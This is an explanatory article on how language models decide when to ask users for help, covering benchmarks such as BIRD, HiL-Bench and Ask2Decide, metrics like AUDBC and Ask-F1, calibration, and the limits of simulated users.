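# When Language Models Should Ask for Help: What They Know Before They Decide

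## The decision to ask, and what a model can know when it makes it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. People use these models to answer questions, write software and search databases. The tasks they give a model often leave out information it needs, such as the definition of a term or an unwritten rule that everyone in the office knows. The model can answer anyway, investigate further, ask a person, or decline. Research on asking for help examines how models choose among these options and when a question is worth the user's time.

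Declining is appropriate when nobody can answer the question. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the weather of 2050 as an example, and argues that "I don't know" is a poor reply whenever an answer exists and the model could find it. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) leaves more room for abstaining. It argues that a model should ask for clarification when the question is unclear and abstain when it is unsure of the facts. Much of the difference comes from the tools available to the models. Baan and colleagues study models that must answer from memory and can't look up a missing fact, while Liu and colleagues give the model a retrieval system, so a missing fact is a reason to search.

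The decision to ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), which studies people rather than language models, describes the choice in terms of expected regret: how much an agent stands to lose, on average, by acting now rather than with full information. Suppose there is a 30% chance of misreading a request. If a misreading takes ten minutes to fix, the expected loss is three minutes, and a question that takes the user five minutes to answer is not worth asking. If a misreading puts a wrong figure in the annual accounts and takes 16 hours to correct, the expected loss is almost five hours, and the same question is worth asking.

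### Lack of skill and lack of information

Models fail for two broad reasons, and asking the user helps with only one of them. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support*, distinguish a model that lacks the competence for a task from one that could do it with additional support, meaning information from a person that makes a correct answer more likely. If a model has every definition it needs but still combines two database tables wrongly, explaining the business terms again wastes the user's time and doesn't fix the error. The user can help a model that combines the tables correctly but guessed the wrong meaning of a term, since one sentence is enough to correct its answer. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a paper on question answering, similarly distinguishes a model that cannot use its context from one whose context is insufficient.

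Both failures produce a wrong answer, but an experimenter can tell them apart by supplying the missing information and trying again. Liu and colleagues used this principle to build ConfuseBench, a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks. They first gave a model a question together with documents that contain the answer, and attributed any failure to limited capability. When the model succeeded, they removed some of the documents, retrieved others, and counted a new failure as a case of missing documents. For ambiguity, they made the question vaguer and kept the cases in which the model failed on the vague version but succeeded after a clarification. Their scheme prescribes longer reasoning for limited capability, a search for missing documents, and a question to the user for ambiguity.

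The sorting depends on an answer key, which a deployed model does not have, so the model has to guess the source of its uncertainty. The sorting also varies by model, since a question too hard for a small model may be easy for a larger one.

A model that lacks information does not need to ask for it if it can find it itself. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore define the skill tested in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* as recognising, in the middle of a task, a gap that neither exploration nor inference can close. The person also has to know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a paper on software engineering, gives two examples of unhelpful questions. Anyone can answer "Can you provide more details?", but the question gives little guidance on what to say. A typical user cannot answer "What is the internal state of the cache manager?"

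### Text-to-SQL and the BIRD dataset

Much of the evidence on asking comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. These databases consist of tables, and a schema lists the tables and their columns. People who need text-to-SQL usually do not know how the database stores its data, so their questions tend to leave out details the query needs. Researchers also like the task because a computer can run the query and check the result.

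Most of this work uses BIRD, a dataset that Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* BIRD pairs 12,751 questions with reference queries over 95 databases from 37 professional domains. Models are usually scored on execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's query and the reference query return identical results.

BIRD also includes human-written hints for many of its questions, which Li and colleagues sort into four categories. Numeric reasoning hints give a calculation, such as a formula for a percentage. Domain knowledge hints give facts from a profession, for example that a hematocrit level (a blood measurement) is above the normal range when it is at least 52. Synonym hints connect the user's word with the stored one, such as "female" with the code F. Value illustrations give the meaning of the entries in a column,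 such as the position code C for "center" in a basketball database.

The hints let researchers imitate a helpful user. Wu and colleagues withhold the hint, let the model decide whether it needs help, and give it the hint if it decides that it does. They can run every question with and without its hint, so they can see what the help changed. The imitation is limited because the model never has to work out what to ask, and the simulated user gives the same prepared hint for a given question, whatever the model's difficulty was.

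Much of this help was also available without a user. Yun and Lee (2025) point out in *SEED* that all the categories except numeric reasoning can come from closely examining the schema, its description files and the stored values. *BIRD-History* (2026) draws on another source, past queries that people wrote for the same database. A model with access to such material has little reason to ask a person how the database encodes "female". So a decision to ask that scores well in an experiment on BIRD can be a poor one in a system where the model can look things up.

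BIRD also contains many errors. Yun and Lee checked the 1,534 questions in its development set, which researchers usually use to test their methods, and found that 148 had no hint and 105 had a faulty one. One faulty hint spells a card's status "restricted" where the database has "Restricted", so a query that copies the hint can miss every matching row. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the questions, hints and reference queries in a smaller official subset and found errors in 263 of its 498 examples. In a separate random sample of 100 development questions, they corrected 41 reference queries and 17 hints. A faulty reference query can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, and a model that was right not to ask for help then appears overconfident.

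### Four kinds of information

What a model can sensibly decide depends on what it has seen. Suppose a company's database has a table of orders and a table of customers that includes each customer's last login. A manager types, "Which customers were active last quarter?"

The *request* is the user's task description and any background that comes with it, such as the schema. Here the request is underspecified because it leaves out something the model needs to do what the manager wants. "Active" could mean that a customer logged in, placed an order or held a paid subscription. A careful reader can spot this gap at once, but cannot tell from the request which meaning the model will pick or whether it will then write a sound query.

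The *draft* is the model's own attempt, before anyone has checked or run it. Suppose the model writes:

`SELECT name FROM customers WHERE last_login BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'`

The draft query now shows that the model took "active" to mean "logged in", but nothing in it marks this as a guess. The SQL is valid and looks the same as it would if the manager had asked about logins. A model that reviews the draft may notice the assumption, or it may take the tidy query as a sign that nothing is wrong.

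The *execution result* is what comes back when the draft runs: rows, an error message or, in programming tasks, the outcome of a test. Here the query returns no rows. The model could not have produced this evidence by thinking longer, and in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, execution results improved decisions to ask more than drafts did. But an empty result has several possible explanations. Nobody may have logged in, the dates may be in a different format, which the model can fix alone, or logins may have been the wrong thing to count.

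On BIRD, an empty result is a strong sign that the draft query is wrong, because when a reference query returned nothing, Li and colleagues had experts adjust the question until the query returned something. In a company's database, however, "none" may be the right answer.

*Findings from exploration* come from looking around before, between or after drafts. This is the work of an agent, a system in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses the next one, often over many steps. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, a text-to-SQL benchmark by Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025), the agent decides when to query the database, read the documentation or ask a simulated user.

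An agent given the manager's question might discover that the login column stops in March, when the company moved to a new login system. That explains the empty result. It might then find a billing document that defines an active customer as one with an order in the past 90 days. If that is the only definition in use, the agent can apply it and say so in its answer. But if the marketing department's saved queries count everyone who opened an email as active, the agent has two definitions and can't tell which one the manager meant. It can then ask the manager to choose between them, which is a much better question than "What do you mean by active?"

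Exploration can also reveal gaps that aren't apparent from the request. Huo and colleagues create some of these on purpose. One of their requests uses the term "urgent care", and the agent must use a knowledge base to trace the term to a score and the score to a formula. The annotators remove the entry for the score, so the agent can't trace the term to the formula. Other gaps closely resemble the manager's. One task from Trinh and colleagues asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor racing but never defines how short a quick stop is.

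Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, use symbols to describe the effect of timing, where *x* is the request, *z* is the model's reasoning, *ŷ* is its answer, and *c* = 1 if the answer is correct. Before it starts, a model can estimate only P(*c* = 1 | *x*), its chance of success on requests like this one. Afterwards it can estimate P(*c* = 1 | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), the chance that this particular answer is right. Suppose the manager means "placed an order", and the model would choose that meaning in four drafts out of ten. If it always succeeds once it has the right meaning, the right estimate before drafting is 0.4. Once the model has written the login draft, the chance that the draft is right is zero, but nothing in the draft reveals this. The later estimate uses more information, and how much it improves depends on what that information contains.

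### Confidence in small numbers

Most methods reduce the model's uncertainty to a confidence score between 0 and 1, which usually estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Some methods score the need for help instead, so a high score is a reason to ask.

One way to get such a number is to use token probabilities. A model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Wu and colleagues ask the model whether it needs hints and tell it to reply with Yes or No. If it gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No a probability of 0.10, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If the threshold is 0.7, the model asks. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares token probability with verbalised confidence, which the model states in words or figures, and self-consistency, which is the agreement among several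 sampled answers. If seven answers out of ten agree, self-consistency is 0.7.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its actual rate of success. When a calibrated model gives answers a confidence of 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 40 right, a gap of 0.1. If it gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 30 right, that gap is zero, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

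Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win, so chance is 0.5. For example, if three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

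A model can be well calibrated but bad at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right, or the reverse. Grimbly gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence in every answer. Its calibration is nearly perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to take to a person. A model that ranks its answers well but reports confidence that is always too high is easier to fix, because rescaling the numbers leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking is enough when a model can ask about a fixed share of tasks, such as a tenth, but calibration matters for a rule such as "ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%".

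Precision and recall measure how well a model decides when to ask for help. Wu and colleagues define precision as the share of requests that fall on tasks the model would otherwise have got wrong, and recall as the share of all such tasks on which it asks. Suppose a model working alone would fail 40 out of 100 tasks, and it asks for help on 30, including 24 of those 40. Its precision is 24/30, or 80%, and its recall is 24/40, or 60%. Asking at random would give a precision of about 40%. A lower threshold for asking catches more of the failures but usually also leads to more unnecessary requests to the user.

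Trinh and colleagues define precision and recall differently. Each of their tasks contains several gaps, so precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. If an agent asks 50 questions, and four of them are relevant and resolve four of the five gaps, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%. Under the task-level definition, a request for help counts as well placed whenever the model would have failed alone, even if it would have failed for lack of skill and the user's reply changes nothing.

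## How to score a model's decisions to ask

Precision and recall show whether a model asks for help on the tasks it would have got wrong. Wu and colleagues separately measure whether the help fixed anything and how often the user had to give it, because precision and recall don't cover either.

User burden, *B*, is the share of tasks on which the model asks for support. If it asks on *A* of *N* tasks, *B* = *A*/*N*. The improvement, called Delta or Δ, is the accuracy that support adds. If support turns *F* answers from wrong to right and *K* answers from right to wrong, Δ = (*F* − *K*)/*N*. (A faulty hint can spoil a right answer, so *K* is not always zero.) The flip rate is the same net number of corrections divided by the number of times the model asked, (*F* − *K*)/*A*. It follows that

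flip rate = (*F* − *K*)/*A* = [(*F* − *K*)/*N*] / [*A*/*N*] = Δ/*B*.

Suppose a model working alone gets six of ten requests wrong. Support would fix three of the six wrong answers and break none of the four right ones. The model asks for support on four requests. It got three of those four wrong on its own, and support fixes two of the three.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| User burden, *B* | times asked / all tasks | 4/10 = 0.4 |
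| Improvement, Δ | net answers fixed / all tasks | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Precision | times asked on a wrong answer / times asked | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | times asked on a wrong answer / all wrong answers | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Flip rate | net answers fixed / times asked | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Two of the four interruptions achieved nothing, one because the model already had the right answer and the other because it stayed wrong even with support. Precision counts only the first as a mistake, so it is higher than the flip rate. Wu and colleagues saw a similar gap in GPT-3.5 when it decided after reading its own draft. The model identified its wrong answers better than chance, but support fixed so few of them that the overall gain was close to that of asking at random.

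The flip rate can mislead too, because a model that asks once in a hundred tasks and corrects its answer that one time has a perfect flip rate and almost no gain. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio, the gain per question, for agents working on long tasks from which the researchers had removed information. On a set of tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised the success rates of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 percentage points. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07, so Sonnet asked more efficiently. On simulated office work, Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio of all, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of trials and gained less than five points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained seven points on the same work with a ratio of 0.08. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the total gain.

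### The Delta-Burden Curve

The table gives values for one threshold for asking. To show the whole trade-off, Wu and colleagues lower the threshold step by step and plot Δ against *B*. At the highest threshold the model never asks, so both are zero. As the threshold falls, the model asks on more requests, starting with those that score highest for needing help, until it asks on all of them. In the example the curve ends at *B* = 1 and Δ = 0.3, because support can fix three answers in ten.

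A model that asks at random with a burden of 0.4 reaches, on average, 40% of the fixable answers, for a Δ of 0.12. Its expected curve is a straight line from the origin to the end point, where the burden is 1 and Δ is 0.3. AUDBC, the normalised area under the Delta-Burden Curve, is the area under the curve divided by the area of a rectangle with width 1 and height 0.3. The area under the straight line is half of that rectangle, so random asking has an expected score of 0.5. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) had already used the same baseline, in which randomly choosing *b*% of examples to clarify achieves *b*% of the available gain.

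The best possible model asks for help on the three fixable requests first. Its curve rises to 0.3 at a burden of 0.3 and then stays flat. The area under the curve is a triangle of ½ × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 plus a rectangle of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 0.255 in total. Dividing by 0.3 gives an AUDBC of 0.85. The score is below 1 even with perfect judgement because the model has to ask three times to get three corrections.

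If support never makes a right answer wrong, the highest possible AUDBC is 1 − *G*/2, where *G* is the gain in accuracy from asking every time. This maximum is higher for models that gain less from support. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, full support raised WizardCoder's accuracy by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by about 20. If support had made no right answers wrong, their maximum scores would have been about 0.95 and 0.90, so WizardCoder could have scored higher while gaining about half as much accuracy. AUDBC can therefore be used to compare methods on the same model, as Wu and colleagues advise, but not to compare different models.

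AUDBC also averages over every level of burden, including levels that no user would accept. Suppose one method ranks the three fixable requests first, third and seventh in its order of asking, and another ranks them second, fourth and fifth. Both have an AUDBC of 0.68. If the user will answer one question in ten tasks, the first method gains 0.1 and the second gains nothing. If the user will answer five questions, the first gains 0.2 and the second 0.3. Zhang and Choi consider large budgets less practical because fewer than half of the examples in their two datasets benefit from clarification. Anyone with a fixed limit on questions should compare Δ at that limit and treat the area as a summary.

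### Ask-F1

The Delta-Burden Curve suits a system that makes one yes-or-no decision per task and receives a prepared hint. An agent writes its own questions and may need several. Trinh and colleagues score these with Ask-F1. They call each gap or contradiction that the agent cannot resolve without asking a blocker. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, *P*, and recall, *R*, which they count over questions and blockers instead of tasks:

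Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The agent that resolved four of five blockers with 50 questions had 80% recall and 8% precision. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88 = 0.145, or 14.5%. Finding the fifth blocker with one of the same 50 questions would raise recall to 100% and precision to 10%, but the score only to 18%. Resolving the original four blockers with ten questions instead of 50 would raise precision to 40% and the score to 53%.

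Ask-F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, regardless of how much a question burdens the user or a mistake harms the business. It also gives partial credit where the task may give none. Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so an agent that finds four out of five fails. Since every task in their benchmark has blockers, the score doesn't measure whether an agent avoids asking questions when nothing is missing.

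### When should the model have asked?

Counting good and bad questions requires a rule for when the model should have asked. Researchers have used three: the model should have asked if its answer was wrong, if the request was underspecified, or if the missing fact changes the best answer. These rules can give different results for the same case. Suppose a manager asks which customers were active last quarter. The model assumes "active" means "logged in", but the manager means "placed an order", and the same customers happened to do both. Under the first rule, the model didn't need to ask, because its list is correct. Under the second, it should have asked, because the request was underspecified. Under the third, it didn't need to ask, because both meanings lead to the same list.

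Wu and colleagues use the wrong-answer label. It needs only an answer key, and it adapts to the model, since a stronger model has fewer reasons to ask. But it also marks errors that come from a lack of skill, which no user could fix, and it counts a lucky guess as a good decision. Trinh and colleagues raise the same problem with lucky guesses in ordinary coding benchmarks, where an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that would have asked.

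The underspecified label describes the request, regardless of what the model does with it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household. He then treated asking as a prediction that a task was incomplete and scored it using precision, recall and F1. Interpreting these scores requires knowing the share of incomplete tasks, because when half are incomplete, an agent that always asks has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

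Other work avoids this problem by reporting clear tasks separately. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives the share of vague tasks on which a model asks and the share of clear tasks it answers directly. It also reports how often a model keeps asking after it has all the information the task requires. *CLEAT* (2026) plots the rate of asking on vague tasks against accuracy on vague and clear tasks combined, and finds that methods with similar asking rates can differ a lot in accuracy.

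An agent does not always need the detail a task leaves out. Pu and colleagues tested this by removing information from simulated office tasks and running agents on the 233 incomplete versions. Agents always failed on 146 of them, sometimes succeeded on 54, and reliably inferred the missing information on 15. The other 18 had become different but complete tasks, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Scoring by the underspecified label would treat asking as the right decision in all these cases.

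It can also miss gaps in the original questions. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify the questions in several common question-answering datasets, and it marked between 16% and more than half of them as underspecified. Models did worse on these questions, and accuracy rose when the researchers rewrote the questions to be complete but kept the same reference answers. A test that treats the original questions in such a dataset as complete will count some sensible requests for clarification as errors.

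### Ask2Decide: facts that change the decision

The third label requires working out the best answer with and without the missing fact. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Questions to Decisions* with an optimisation solver, a program that finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, appeared in November 2026 and has 43 planning tasks in areas such as delivery routing, job scheduling and staffing. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts, such as a closed road or a driver who must return early.

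The solver gives each plan a loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, capped at 1. The value of a missing fact is its regret:

regret = min over plans *x* of max(loss of *x* if the fact does not hold, loss of *x* if it does).

Suppose a van's best route is 100 km long if it can return at any time, and 135 km if it must be back by 10:00. The short route fails if there is a deadline. The long route works either way, but is 35% longer than necessary if there is no deadline. The safest choice without asking is the long route, with a regret of 0.35. Ask2Decide uses worst-case regret, so an unlikely fact can count as much as a likely one. Tsvilodub and colleagues use expected regret, which weights each loss by its probability.

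A fact can lower the best possible result and still have no regret. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so asking about the price wouldn't have helped. A fact's regret also depends on what the agent already knows. In a ride-planning task, the early return of one vehicle has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.007 for one that also knows all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has no regret for the first agent and a regret of 0.141 for the second. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if its regret is above zero in either case.

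The controls are irrelevant facts, called twins, that resemble the relevant ones. In the ride-planning task, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan, and vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't. The wording doesn't show which deadline matters. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. After asking, the agent submits a plan, and if the operator rejects it, the agent may revise it twice.

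Tang and colleagues ran four models with a simulated operator, then ran them again with every missing fact supplied at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts uncovered | Irrelevant twins uncovered | Loss of first plan | Loss of final plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
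| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant ones. This difference is small, and it is uncertain because each task was run only once. It disappeared on the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove which plan was best. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on those and uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of their irrelevant twins. Missing information caused far more failed plans than poor planning did. The first plan was impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks when the models had to ask for facts, and on 5–28% when they were given all of them.

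The comparison with twins is somewhat harsh on the models. The solver computes a twin's regret from the actual fact, which the agent learns only by asking. An agent that asks when vehicle 2 must be back doesn't know whether the answer will be 10:40, which is harmless, or 9:00, which might force a change of plan. Some questions about twins were therefore reasonable when the agent asked them, and even a perfect planner might ask a few. This objection applies less to the other result, that the models failed to uncover about half or more of the facts that mattered.

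The table also shows why the first plan should be scored. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after its plans were rejected. The other three models' losses started far apart and ended nearly equal. An agent can use rejections to repair its plan by trial and error, so the final result is a poor measure of how well it asked.

### The limits of simulated users

How much an agent learns from a rejection depends on who rejects the plan. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, and many said little more than that the plan was wrong. An uncalibrated simulated user, which is a language model given the same facts and simple instructions, left out the fact in 7% of such replies. The participants weren't experts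 in these jobs and worked from notes, so the rate among real dispatchers could differ.

This matters for any benchmark in which an agent can either ask first or act first and wait for a correction. A simulated user who nearly always supplies the missing fact makes acting first look like it has little downside. With people, the agent may have to guess again or ask the question it skipped. The effect on final plans in these sessions was small, with 7.6% impossible to carry out with human operators and 6.1% with the simulated one. The difference in first plans was larger and went the other way, at 32.9% with human operators and 48.5% with the simulated one. A simulated user can therefore make the same agent look worse before feedback and slightly better after it.

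Tang and colleagues used the human sessions to calibrate a second simulated operator, which leaves out the correcting fact in 48% of such replies. Its effect on scores was mixed. In a single run on 24 tasks, the agent reached the best plan 20 times with the calibrated operator and 17 times with the uncalibrated one, but its average final loss was higher with the calibrated operator (0.167 against 0.136). More lifelike replies don't guarantee that scores will match those from sessions with people.

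The users in the other experiments are even simpler. Wu and colleagues supply a complete hint whenever the model asks. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, a simulated person gives the exact missing information if a question targets a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". If a question covers two blockers, the simulated person answers only one, although a real colleague would probably answer both. Fixed replies make the results easy to reproduce, and the model that judges the questions agreed well with human labels (97% precision and 91% recall). But the scores measure asking under ideal conditions, where the user knows the answer, understands the question and replies in full.

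Simulated users may also volunteer information that the agent should have to ask for. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. A simulated customer often opens with a full name, email address and order number, while a real customer might write only that they need help with a return. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users.

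An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks ranged from 67% to 76%. Simulated users can understate or overstate how well an agent does with people. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39% of the time with people. Some of the rise from zero would appear in any repeat, because the researchers had picked those tasks for their score of zero. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain that way, since 39% is below the agent's average with the same people.

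A simulated user's knowledge can distort the results too. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies at the same points in conversations with an assistant. Real users objected after 20.5% of the messages that challenged their position and 8.2% of those that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulated user objected 27.1% of the time in both cases, and mostly when the assistant's position was wrong. An agent that states an assumption and relies on the user to correct it would look safer with this simulated user than with a person who doesn't notice the mistake. Another GPT-based simulated user and two based on Claude came closer to real users, so each simulated user needs to be checked separately.

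Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then checking whether the ranking holds with people on a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. For a policy on when to ask, the comparison between asking first and acting first is the most worth repeating with people, because its result depends on how much the user says after a mistake.

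## Choosing what the model sees first: the request, its draft or the result of running it

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested how much a model needs to see before it can decide well whether to ask for help. Seven models decided whether they needed support on questions from BIRD, first from the request alone, then with their own draft, and then with the draft and its execution result. All seven made their best decisions after seeing the execution result. Adding only the draft improved the decisions of four models and worsened those of the other three.

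### Three methods and one prompt

The models were WizardCoder 34B, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The support was BIRD's human-written hint for the question.

Suppose a user asks which customers were active last quarter. With *Direct Ask*, the model reads the request and the database schema, then decides whether it needs a hint. With *Write then Ask*, it first writes a query, perhaps one that filters customers by their last login. A second prompt then shows it the request and the draft query, and it decides whether it needs a hint. With *Execute then Ask*, the database runs the draft before the model decides, so the model also sees the result, such as an empty table.

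The rest of the prompt is always the same. It tells the model to decide whether it needs additional hints to write the SQL correctly, and warns that its evaluation will count how often it asks for them. The model must answer Yes or No, and the probabilities of the two words give the score used to compute its Delta-Burden Curve.

If the model asks for help, it gets the hint and writes a new query from the schema, the question and the hint, without seeing its first draft or the execution result again. If it doesn't ask, it has to submit its first draft, even if it has just seen an error that it could have fixed without help. The extra information can therefore improve only the decision to ask. For a given model, all three methods have the same accuracy without support and the same accuracy with full support. They differ only in which tasks they bring to the user first, and AUDBC measures how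 good that order is.

| Model | Direct Ask | Write then Ask | Execute then Ask | Accuracy without support | Accuracy with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder | 0.492 | 0.476 | 0.510 | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0.483 | 0.450 | 0.499 | 17.7% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.585 | 23.6% | 41.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.439 | 0.474 | 0.631 | 30.6% | 46.7% |
| Mixtral | 0.530 | 0.568 | 0.624 | 24.2% | 41.3% |
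| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.664 | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.548 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 31.0% | 51.2% |

Random asking scores 0.5. Six models beat it with Execute then Ask, and Llama 3 matched it. The first four models in the table never beat 0.5 without the execution result. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the smallest differences, such as the one between GPT-4 Turbo's 0.576 and 0.581, may be due to chance.

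These scores can be converted into gains in accuracy. If GPT-4 Turbo asks on every question, its accuracy rises by 17.5 points. Averaged over all levels of user burden, random asking gains half of that, or 8.7 points. Execute then Ask gains 0.664 × 17.5, or 11.6 points, which is 2.9 more than random asking. Direct Ask gains 1.3 points more than random asking, and Write then Ask 1.4. Wu and colleagues don't calculate these averages, which are derived here from their published figures. If hints never made a right answer wrong, asking in the best possible order would gain about 7.2 points more than random asking. GPT-4 Turbo therefore got about 40% of the possible improvement with the execution result and less than 20% with the draft alone.

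The prompt may have put Write then Ask at a disadvantage. The model is asked whether it needs hints "to generate the SQL correctly" and told to answer No if it is already confident that it can. This wording suits a model that has not started, but one that has already written a query could be asked, for example, which parts it guessed. Wu and colleagues kept the prompt fixed so that only the information changed. This makes the comparison fair, but a prompt written for reviewing drafts might work better.

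### Spotting an error and being able to fix it

With Write then Ask, GPT-3.5 spotted its wrong answers better than chance, but its low flip rate left its AUDBC slightly below that of random asking. GPT-3.5 got 69.4% of the questions wrong without support, and a hint on every question raised its accuracy by only 16 points, so the hints fixed fewer than one in four of its errors. A model can therefore spot wrong answers very well and still use most of its requests on errors that the hint doesn't fix.

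Imagine a method that asks on every wrong answer before any right one, but can't tell which errors a hint would fix. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, its curve rises in a straight line until the burden reaches *w*, and then stays flat. Assuming again that hints never spoil a right answer,

AUDBC = 1 − *w*/2.

For GPT-3.5 this is 1 − 0.694/2 = 0.65. Perfect error detection would therefore score only 0.65 if the model could not predict which errors the hint would fix. GPT-3.5 came close with Execute then Ask, scoring 0.631. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.664, slightly above its own figure of 0.657, so its decisions may also have depended on which errors the hint could fix.

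GPT-3.5's flip rate may be low because the drafts it doubted were mostly long, difficult queries. A model may notice that such a query looks wrong and still be unable to write a better one after someone explains a term. Wu and colleagues didn't sort the errors by cause, so their experiment can't confirm this. In a real system, a developer can check by supplying help on a sample of the tasks where the model asks for it. If most answers stay wrong, the model needs a different kind of help or more skill, and a better rule for asking won't achieve much.

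### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Some companies don't give users access to their models' token probabilities, so Wu and colleagues repeated Execute then Ask with a prompt that tells the model to state, to five decimal places, the probability that it needs hints. They also added Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, for which they had no token probabilities.

| Model | AUDBC from token probabilities | AUDBC from stated confidence |
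|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder | 0.510 | 0.501 |
| Llama 3 | 0.499 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.585 | 0.496 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.631 | 0.595 |
| Mixtral | 0.624 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.664 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.599 | 0.515 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | not available | 0.562 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not available | 0.617 |

Six of the seven original models did worse with stated confidence. GPT-4 Turbo fell from the best score in the experiment to below random asking, although it had seen the same drafts and execution results. Mixtral's score hardly changed, and Llama 3's improved. Gemini and Claude beat random asking, so stated confidence can work when nothing else is available. But a model that makes good decisions in one format can make poor ones in the other, so a developer who changes the format has to test the decisions again.

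### Which execution results help

An execution result can be an error message, an empty table or a column of numbers. Wu and colleagues don't report which of these improved the models' decisions. Other work on detecting faulty queries gives some idea of which might help.

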